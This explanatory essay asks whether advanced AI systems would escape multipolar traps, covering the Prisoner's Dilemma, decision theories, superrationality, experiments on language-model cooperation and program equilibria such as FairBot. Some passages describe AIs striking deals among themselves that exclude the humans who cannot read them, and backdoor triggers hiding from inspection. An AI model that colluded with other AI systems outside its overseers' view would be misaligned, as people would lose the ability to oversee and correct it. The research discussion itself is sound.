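# Would Sufficiently Rational Agents Avoid Multipolar Traps? Coordination and Competition among Advanced AI Systems

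## What is a multipolar trap, and what would it mean to be rational enough to avoid one?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several independent parties each make the choice that is best for themselves, and the result is worse for all of them than another outcome they could have reached. In an arms race, for example, each country buys weapons because its neighbours do, but all of them would be richer, and no less safe, if nobody did. The trap is "multipolar" because no single party is strong enough to impose the better outcome. Writers on the future of AI similarly call a scenario multipolar when several AI systems or groups hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Some expect AI systems much more intelligent than people to foresee such traps and avoid them. Whether that is plausible depends on how the traps work and what kind of intelligence these writers mean.

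### Fish farms and rats

Much of the discussion goes back to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander takes the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem and uses it for whatever keeps people in arrangements that none of them want. He gives fourteen examples, one of them numerical.

A thousand identical fish farms owned by competing companies share a lake. In clean water, each earns $1,000 a month. The waste from any one farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If a farmer named Steve then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699.

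Switching off his filter saves Steve $300 and costs him $1 in dirtier water. He gains $299 however many others have already done it. The other farms lose $999 between them, but Steve bears none of that loss. Once 300 farms have switched off, the polluters are back to the $700 they would have earned with every filter running. At 400, they earn $600 and the farmers who still filter earn $300, yet each of those farmers would still earn more by stopping. A pact alone doesn't help much, because every farmer wants it to exist but would rather be the only one outside it. In Alexander's story, everyone signs one except a man named Mike, who then earns $999, and the other farmers start switching off their filters again.

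A second example involves no calculation. Rats arrive on an island full of food and breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. Selection drives this process, as bookkeeping did on the lake. This is a problem for the hope that wisdom will be enough, because a wise rat that foresees the process and declines to take part leaves fewer descendants.

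Alexander lists four things that keep traps from making the world much worse. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that nobody has to sacrifice everything to survive. Physical limits also restrain competition, so a sect that wants as many children as possible is still limited by the length of a pregnancy. Many competitions reward pleasing people, so a coffee plantation has to make coffee that customers will buy and offer jobs that workers will take. Finally, people coordinate, meaning they make agreements and have some way to enforce them.

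Alexander trusts only coordination, because the other restraints can be removed. Technology can overcome physical limits, agents that copy themselves quickly can use up any surplus, and robots can replace the workers whom the plantation had to please. But he points out that coordination can fail too. Governments, guilds and churches consist of people who compete with each other for jobs and status, so these institutions can fall into traps of their own. The hope that very intelligent AIs would escape multipolar traps rests mostly on the idea that they would be far better at making and keeping agreements.

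### The games underneath

Game theorists reduce such situations to a few choices and payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it "dominates" cooperation, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Defection is still better if Row is unsure what Column will do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields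 1 + 4*p*, which is larger by 1 + *p* whatever the value of *p*.

The public goods game extends this to groups. Four players hold 10 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each player gets back only 0.4 of a unit for every unit they give, a loss of 0.6, so a selfish player gives nothing. If all four reason like this, they keep their 10, whereas if all give everything, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each receives 16. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, and it worsens as the group grows because each giver gets back a smaller share. Steve's filter turns $300 into $1,000 of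 benefit across the lake, a higher multiplier than 1.6, but only $1 of that benefit goes to him.

Both games are social dilemmas, in which individual gain conflicts with the gain of the group. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and moving from there to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, but neither player can make that move alone.

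An equilibrium can be much worse than this. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anybody who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but complies. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the better outcome is also stable, because if the whole country stopped at once, nobody would have any reason to start again. The difficulty is in moving from one equilibrium to the other.

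The Stag Hunt has the same feature. In the version in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above about 55 percent. Talk can be enough to get both to hunt stag, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by following through.

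In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the one who goes straight gets 1.5. The game again has two stable outcomes, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Talk is less useful, because a driver who hears "I am going straight" can pretend not to have heard. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe. If one driver credibly commits to going straight, the other does better by swerving, but if both commit, they crash.

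The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are collective action problems, in which the parties agree on which outcome would be better but cannot trust each other to bring it about. Chicken is a bargaining problem. Both drivers prefer any deal to a crash, but they want different deals. The political scientist James Fearon looked for the causes of war in failures to strike a deal. Real cases often mix the two problems. If some of the fish farms were much bigger than others, their owners would have to agree on who pays for the filters before cheating became a concern.

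Situations with no room for cooperation are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two choices each. It has 144 types, based only on how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. An agent that couldn't cooperate would therefore miss gains in almost every situation.

### Rational in which sense?

People use "sufficiently rational" in at least four senses, and the Prisoner's Dilemma comes out differently depending on which one they mean.

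In the narrowest sense, a rational agent picks the action with the best expected result, given its beliefs and aims. Being more rational in this sense does not help agents avoid multipolar traps. Steve calculated correctly when he switched off his filter, and he would have done it sooner if he had been cleverer.

Somebody who thinks that ideal agents would cooperate may instead have in mind a different decision theory, or rule for choosing the best action. The calculation with *p* assumed that Column's probability of cooperating stays fixed while Row decides. That assumption looks doubtful if Column is an exact copy of Row and will reason in the same way. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its act causes. One that follows evidential decision theory also considers what the act is evidence for, and one that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were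 setting the output of a procedure that its copies also run. Perrault and Wilder (2026) note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that the three theories differ on exactly when an agent should cooperate with copies of itself. Greater intelligence does not obviously determine which theory an agent will follow.

Rationality can also mean knowledge and foresight, and in some games these are all the players lack. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing which problem to work on. One will work on either problem as long as they work together, while the other strictly prefers problem C. If the flexible researcher knows this, both choose C; otherwise, they may end up on different problems. More knowledge would not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players already fully understand the game.

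Foresight can even make things worse. If two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times and both know there will be ten rounds, both defect in the last round because there is no later round to influence. Their choices in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires each player to know that the other knows, and so on, to a depth at least equal to the number of rounds. Dafoe and colleagues point out that with shallower mutual knowledge, the reasoning cannot fully unravel cooperation. Two players who see less far ahead might therefore earn close to 30 points each, while two perfect reasoners earn 10 each.

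Finally, calling agents "rational" can mean that they have better tools for binding themselves. Suppose Row can commit to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so ordinary self-interest leads to mutual cooperation. The commitment changes the game without making either player kinder or requiring an unusual decision theory. Dafoe and colleagues report Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. Calling this rationality is a little odd, since a contract depends on courts at least as much as on the person who signs it. But very capable agents might well be better at inventing such devices, and the optimistic case is strongest here.

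Someone who says that superintelligent AIs would obviously cooperate may not be disagreeing with someone who says that defection dominates. Defection does dominate for agents with fixed payoffs, independent choices and no means of commitment, but the first person may be thinking of agents for which one of those conditions doesn't hold.

### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called the optimistic view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that as AI develops into artificial general intelligence (AGI), it becomes so good at cooperating that AGIs can solve global coordination problems among themselves. Alternatively, AIs might become good at cooperating but not good enough to solve those problems, or they might turn out worse at cooperating with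 each other than people are.

Dafoe cares about the hypothesis because, if it is true, developers who solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their principals intend) could leave arms races, climate change and other global collective action problems to the aligned AIs. If it is false, solving alignment could still end badly, with great powers each commanding a powerful AI that faithfully serves its side in a conflict. Dafoe adds in the same interview that a world that coordinated well could get by with alignment only nine-tenths solved, because it could agree to use AI only where it was safe.

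The hypothesis is a conjecture, unlike the result that defection dominates, which follows from the payoffs. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, gave some reasons to believe it. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so capable systems should learn it. AIs can also negotiate at far greater length than humans would have patience for. And a developer can test a model many times and show that it always accepts a certain kind of bargain, which is good evidence about what its exact copies will do.

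Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI development will produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, but he doubted for several reasons that this skill will be unlimited. People share a biology and much of their culture, and they can roughly guess what other people want. AIs might have much stranger goals. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that doubles it or wipes it out, but an AI that values each extra unit of wealth equally would be indifferent. AIs could also be harder to read, since a negotiator has little reason to let the other side inspect its inner workings. Even an inspection might miss a hidden trigger that reverses the system's behaviour.

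These doubts do not apply equally to all AIs. Two instances of the same model have more in common than any two people, and Perrault and Wilder suggest that sufficiently similar agents may need little explicit communication, because each can predict the other. Strangeness and secrecy are more of a problem between systems built by rival companies or governments, which are the systems that would have to cooperate to end an arms race.

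### Being good at cooperation and being nice

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a cooperative disposition is different from cooperative skill, so the politeness and eagerness to help of current chatbots do not settle the matter. A cooperative disposition is the wish to benefit others. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and secure outcomes that benefit everyone involved, and even a quite selfish agent can have plenty of it. The research programme that Dafoe and colleagues proposed concerns skill and takes the agents' preferences as given. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) similarly defines cooperative intelligence as achieving mutually beneficial goals across many environments and with many kinds of partner.

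Agents' concern for one another also matters because it changes their payoffs, but a little concern may not be enough. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and that his conclusions change if people are assumed to be 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Suppose this means that a fish farmer values a rival's dollar at five cents. Running his filter saves the other farms $999, which is worth about $50 to him, and saves him $1. The filter costs $300, so he would leave it on only if he valued a rival's dollar at about 30 cents or more. Slight kindness would have to protect the lake in some other way, perhaps by making people willing to shun polluters.

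Kindness can also change one problem into another. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above add half of the other's payoff to their own, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each, but defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, so each is still tempted to defect if the other cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. Each player now wants to do the opposite of what the other does, as in Chicken, and the trust problem has become a dispute over who gives way. Cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other does only when each player values the other's payoff at more than two-thirds of their own.

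Dafoe does not expect niceness to last where it would require a large sacrifice. He told 80,000 Hours that a person who sends an AI to negotiate a deal wants a faithful delegate, not one that gives things away out of general goodwill. The outcome then depends on whether two delegates, each loyal to a different principal, can find a deal that suits both principals.

An agent may help another out of concern for it or because their goals happen to coincide, and it is hard to tell which from behaviour. Perrault and Wilder propose looking at cases where the two reasons would lead to different behaviour. If a copy's reward is opposed to the agent's own, an agent that helps out of concern for the group should keep helping, while one that helps only because copies share its goals should stop.

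## Does rationality by itself tell an agent to cooperate?

Suppose two agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, care nothing for each other and cannot make binding commitments. If rationality alone is enough to make agents cooperate, it should be enough here. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, because they disagree about what an agent may infer from its own choice about the other agent's choice.

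### Hofstadter's letter

According to Douglas Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, describes trying the game on twenty friends. Each had to send him a C (cooperate) or a D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and nothing, so everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told his friends not to confer, and to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves.

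Fourteen players defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". If everybody else's choice is already fixed, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever they chose.

Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever is outside the agent's control, as Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023). That includes the other player's move, so a causal decision theorist has to accept the dominance argument. Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round and defected without qualms.

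Hofstadter had hoped that most of his friends would cooperate. He points out that two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the game, it must give every rational player the same answer, since they all face the same situation. Either they all choose C and get $57 each, or they all choose D and get $19 each, so a rational player should choose C. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so.

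A defender of the dominance argument can accept that perhaps all rational players give the same answer, but it doesn't follow that the answer is C. If it is D, rational players never had a chance of winning the $57. Hofstadter treats both results as open until the player has finished reasoning. He accepts the odd consequence that you should cooperate even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk.

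Superrationality also works less well when the best outcome requires people to do different things. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people if exactly one of them sends a telegram. Identical reasoners can't pick a winner, so their best strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1 in 20. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then about 38 percent.

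Players can also lose confidence in one another. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10 percent, which means each of them must be about 89 percent reliable. A player who suspects the others might waver, and realises they suspect the same of everyone else, has a good reason to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and he thinks brighter players would fall into it faster.

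### Playing against a copy

Hofstadter's argument is more persuasive for exact copies than for his friends, who were only loosely similar to one another. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version in which an agent and her perfect psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A causal decision theorist defects because she reasons that her choice won't affect her twin's. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

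Evidential and functional decision theorists would both cooperate. The evidential theorist's own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she compares an almost certain million with an almost certain thousand. The functional theorist treats her choice as settling her twin's, which is natural to say but hard to formalize. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the twin's policy would have to be downstream of the agent's own. In a physical model it is not, because neither twin acts on the other, so the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causation. Functional decision theory also has few followers among academic philosophers. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that the referee later posted online, argues that their account is wrong.

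Causal decision theorists can sometimes get the million in Newcomb's problem too. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), imagines an agent who learns today that someone will copy her overnight and that the copies will play each other tomorrow. If she can commit herself today to cooperating, she should, because this will cause every copy to cooperate. Her commitment would not cause copies that already exist to cooperate.

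Knowing too much about the other players can remove an agent's reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts players almost perfectly tells one of them that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Her own choice then gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs, so she does better by defecting. The same would be true if the postal worker had said that everyone else was cooperating. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing any predictions. The example counts against the idea that AIs would cooperate because they can predict each other. An AI that predicts a rival from the rival's past record is in the same position as the player who has heard the postal worker's prediction.

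People may already reason a little like this. In experiments that Oesterheld cites, 97 percent of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84 percent did when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63 percent did when they didn't know the other's choice. Dominance reasoning can't explain the lower figure, though Oesterheld notes that it is usually attributed to irrationality.

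### How similar do the players have to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. If you cooperate, you get 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*p*. If you defect, you get 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, which averages *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when

3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7,

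which is about 71 percent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose choices match with a probability of 80 percent. With the payoffs used here, cooperating would earn each of them 2.4 on average and defecting 1.8. At 70 percent, the figures are 2.1 and 2.2, so they should defect.

A record of agreement is not enough, because the other player must be likely to match your choice whichever choice you make. Two agents that each independently defect 95 percent of the time will make the same choice in about 90 percent of their games, but if one of them cooperates, the other is still 95 percent likely to defect. At the threshold of 5/7, your cooperating has to make the other player's cooperation 43 percentage points more likely than your defecting would.

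A weaker link between agents' choices is enough if one choice benefits many others. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter's, each of twenty players can either take $5 or give $2 to each of the other nineteen. Giving pays if it makes each of the others at least about 13 percentage points more likely to give. On Alexander's lake, Steve should leave his filter running if doing so makes every other farmer 30 percentage points more likely to run theirs. A thousand fish farmers seem unlikely to think that much alike. Oesterheld says the conditions for superrationality are usually not met on Earth, and he applies the idea to agents in distant parts of a vast universe instead.

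AI models may be an exception. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine language models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When told that the other player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, six of the nine switched to full cooperation at between 60 and 80 percent similarity. The calculation above gives a threshold of 75 percent for these payoffs, but many of the models assumed that a player who did not mirror them would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

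In their written reasoning, the models almost always appealed to their own payoffs and rarely to both players' welfare, so they seem to have cooperated out of something like superrationality. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent similarity, and it tended to reason about the other agent as a separate decision-maker, much as Nagel had. Some of the cooperation was poorly founded, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which is no evidence of what the other player will do.

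### Would very good reasoners think alike?

Some writers on AI risk expect AIs from rival companies to become alike as they improve, even though they would not start out as copies. They argue that for any given goal and situation, some action serves the goal best, and reasoning is a way of finding it. Poor reasoners make many different mistakes, so their conclusions should converge on the truth as their reasoning improves. On this view, superintelligent AIs would make decisions in nearly the same way even if their goals were very different. Each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and could treat its own choice as settling theirs. They would then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. Planning to cheat wouldn't help, because the others would arrive at the same plan and they would all lose.

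This is Hofstadter's argument applied to superintelligences instead of his friends. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) agrees that highly capable agents may converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem, and he expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he doubts that they will converge on one way of dealing with each other. He writes mainly about bargaining, but his objections also apply here.

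Agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. Two agents may both accept evidential decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or use different shortcuts. Suppose the first estimates *p* at 80 percent and the second at 60 percent. If the threshold for cooperating is 71 percent, the first cooperates and the second defects, although both have applied the theory correctly. If the first agent foresees this, it will lower its estimate and defect as well.

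DiGiovanni also argues that the best way to reason about other agents depends on who those agents are. An AI whose partners mostly give way will learn different habits from one whose partners mostly retaliate, and each AI's habits may be the best for its surroundings. AIs may also face important decisions long before they are close to being ideal reasoners.

Competition might still favour the right decision theory, if agents that cooperate with similar agents grow richer than those that don't. DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure in that direction, because causal decision theorists will also make commitments whenever others can see and respond to them. A commenter on his post objected that an agent which keeps making such commitments has in effect given up causal decision theory. DiGiovanni replied that the theories still differ when nobody can observe the commitment. Acting as if one had made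 it then just leaves the agent worse off, so he expects selection to work against it. He also cites research in which some forms of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, lead to causal-style choices.

The limited evidence on convergence is mixed. Philosophers test decision theories on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it foresaw that you would leave a smaller prize behind. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent of professional philosophers would take both prizes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent would leave the smaller one, as evidential decision theory recommends. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Language models seem to be moving towards the evidential view. Kundu and colleagues quote an evaluation by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that more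 capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

Experiments with language models suggest that similar reasoning ability doesn't lead to similar cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. These models are far from superintelligent, so cooperation rates could still converge in more capable systems. For now, the argument from similarity is fairly strong for copies of one model and speculative for AIs with different origins.

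### Cooperation without goodwill

AIs that cooperated on these grounds would not necessarily be friendly to anyone else. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would cooperate with its twin because that leads to more paperclips. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that a functional agent stops cooperating when the other player does not share its decision function. It would also defect against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock's move is the same whatever the agent does. The exception would be an agent that expects to meet others who will judge it by how it treated the rock.

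A person can be in the same position as the rock. Such an agent has a reason to cooperate only if its partner can distinguish agents that would keep their side of a deal from those that only appear likely to, and acts on the difference. People who can't understand an AI's workings would mostly fail to do this, so AIs might leave them out of their deals.

### Playing again and again

Most real rivals meet more than once. Even a selfish causal decision theorist can then have a reason to cooperate, because what it does now affects what the other player does later.

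Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. Both players follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*) on average. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

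3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If another round is 90 percent likely, steady cooperation is worth 30 and cheating only 14. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. The same calculation works if *δ* instead stands for patience, meaning how much an agent values the next round's payoff compared with this one's.

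On Alexander's lake, the farmers could agree that everyone will switch off their filters for good if anyone does. A farmer who cheated would earn $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, so the pact would hold for any *δ* above about 0.3. But the other farmers would have to notice their monthly income dropping from $700 to $699. Under such a rule, a single accident also ends cooperation permanently. If two players using grim trigger each have a 1 percent chance of defecting by accident in any round, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average.

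The players must also not know when the game will end, or at least not act on that knowledge. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

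Patience makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they can produce are possible in some equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the others can't hold a player below 1, because a player can always defect.

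Permanent defection therefore remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. If Column is going to defect in every round, Row's best response is to defect too. Other equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Row defects in every other round while Column always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Row averages 4 per round and Column 1.5. Column accepts this because permanent defection would yield only 1 per round. This arrangement is stable only if *δ* is at least about 0.85, so greater patience can allow exploitation that less patient players would not tolerate.

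Alexander's country of electric shocks works similarly, and even very farsighted citizens would still comply there. Row and Column have a further difficulty. Even if they can talk and both want to escape permanent defection, Row will prefer the arrangement that gives Row 4 and Column 1.5 to the one that gives them 3 each.

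## Can agents escape by reading each other's code or building a joint successor?

Repeated play gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it expects to meet the other agent again. Software agents have another way to cooperate, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. An AI that showed its code to a rival could make a credible commitment without a court to enforce it or the prospect of meeting again. Several AIs might even hand everything they own to one new AI that pursues a compromise of their goals, leaving no rivals to fall into a trap.

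### Programs that recognise their copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects. Suppose Row submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If Column submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects, so Column gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among players who choose programs.

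Cooperating this way doesn't require an unusual decision theory. Unlike an agent playing against her twin, Column can affect what the other side does, because Row's program reads hers. So if Column is a selfish causal decision theorist and expects Row to submit the copy-matching program, she will submit it too. If she expects Row's program to defect regardless of what it reads, she does best to defect, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

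The same idea could save Alexander's lake. Suppose each farmer installs a controller that runs the filter only if the other 999 controllers contain the same code. Steve earns $700 if he installs it, but if he doesn't, every other filter switches off and he earns nothing.

But a farmer whose controller contained one extra space would also switch off every other filter. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that such trivial differences can turn cooperation into defection. A harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", has the same effect. If two companies wrote their AIs separately, the code would never match unless they had agreed on it beforehand. The scheme suits copies of one AI model better, since they are identical files. Even then, two copies may be working for different people under different instructions, and a comparison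 would have to cover the instructions too.

Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, but it covers only payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently. As in repeated games, the results can be unequal. In one equilibrium, Column always cooperates while Row cooperates 60 percent of the time. Row averages 3.8 and Column only 1.8, but Column would get less with any other program.

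### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move, but if both players do this, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

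When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. This outcome is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both searches for a proof would fail and both programs would defect. Both searches succeed because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

A proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" about a particular sentence, then it can prove the sentence itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case, in which a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove a contradiction.

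If the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find it. The proof would show that the other FairBot cooperates, so each would cooperate, making the sentence true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can itself prove that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the sentence. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

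This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld told AXRP that if two programs each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected on finding one, both would defect by the same logic. Since either prediction is self-fulfilling, the designer has to choose the one that leads to cooperation.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that their proof systems can differ somewhat too. FairBot's main weakness is that it also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 3 where it could have had 5. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it would defect against a program that always cooperates.

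FairBot as described can't be fully implemented, because no procedure can always determine whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this with FairBots that give up after checking every proof up to a certain length. They still cooperate with each other if that length is great enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of such limited programs into Lean, software that checks proofs mechanically.

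### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the obvious method by adding randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

Suppose *e* is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Row's program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates Column's program, which has the same chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates Row's. The chain is certain to end, because each new simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last. The innermost program cooperates, the program running it copies that move, and so on back up to the real one. Row's program therefore always cooperates, after an average of (1 − *e*)/*e* = 19 simulations. Column's program does the same, using its own random numbers.

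Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 percent of the time and gets 0. The other 95 percent of the time, it runs the defector once and copies its defection, so both get 1. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 and the defector 1.2, but the defector's owner could have got 3 by submitting a cooperative program. With these payoffs, a program that defects only occasionally also averages less than 3, provided that *e* is at most one third.

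Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The chain of simulations replaces the earlier rounds, so the players get some of the benefits of repetition in a game they play only once. With a smaller *e*, the program cooperates with defectors less often, but the chain is longer. When *e* is 0.01, the chain averages 99 simulations.

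Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that his program, FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, despite being built on different principles. The copy-matching program defects against all three. The compatibility of the other programs is encouraging for AIs from rival developers, who would not have to settle on one method in advance.

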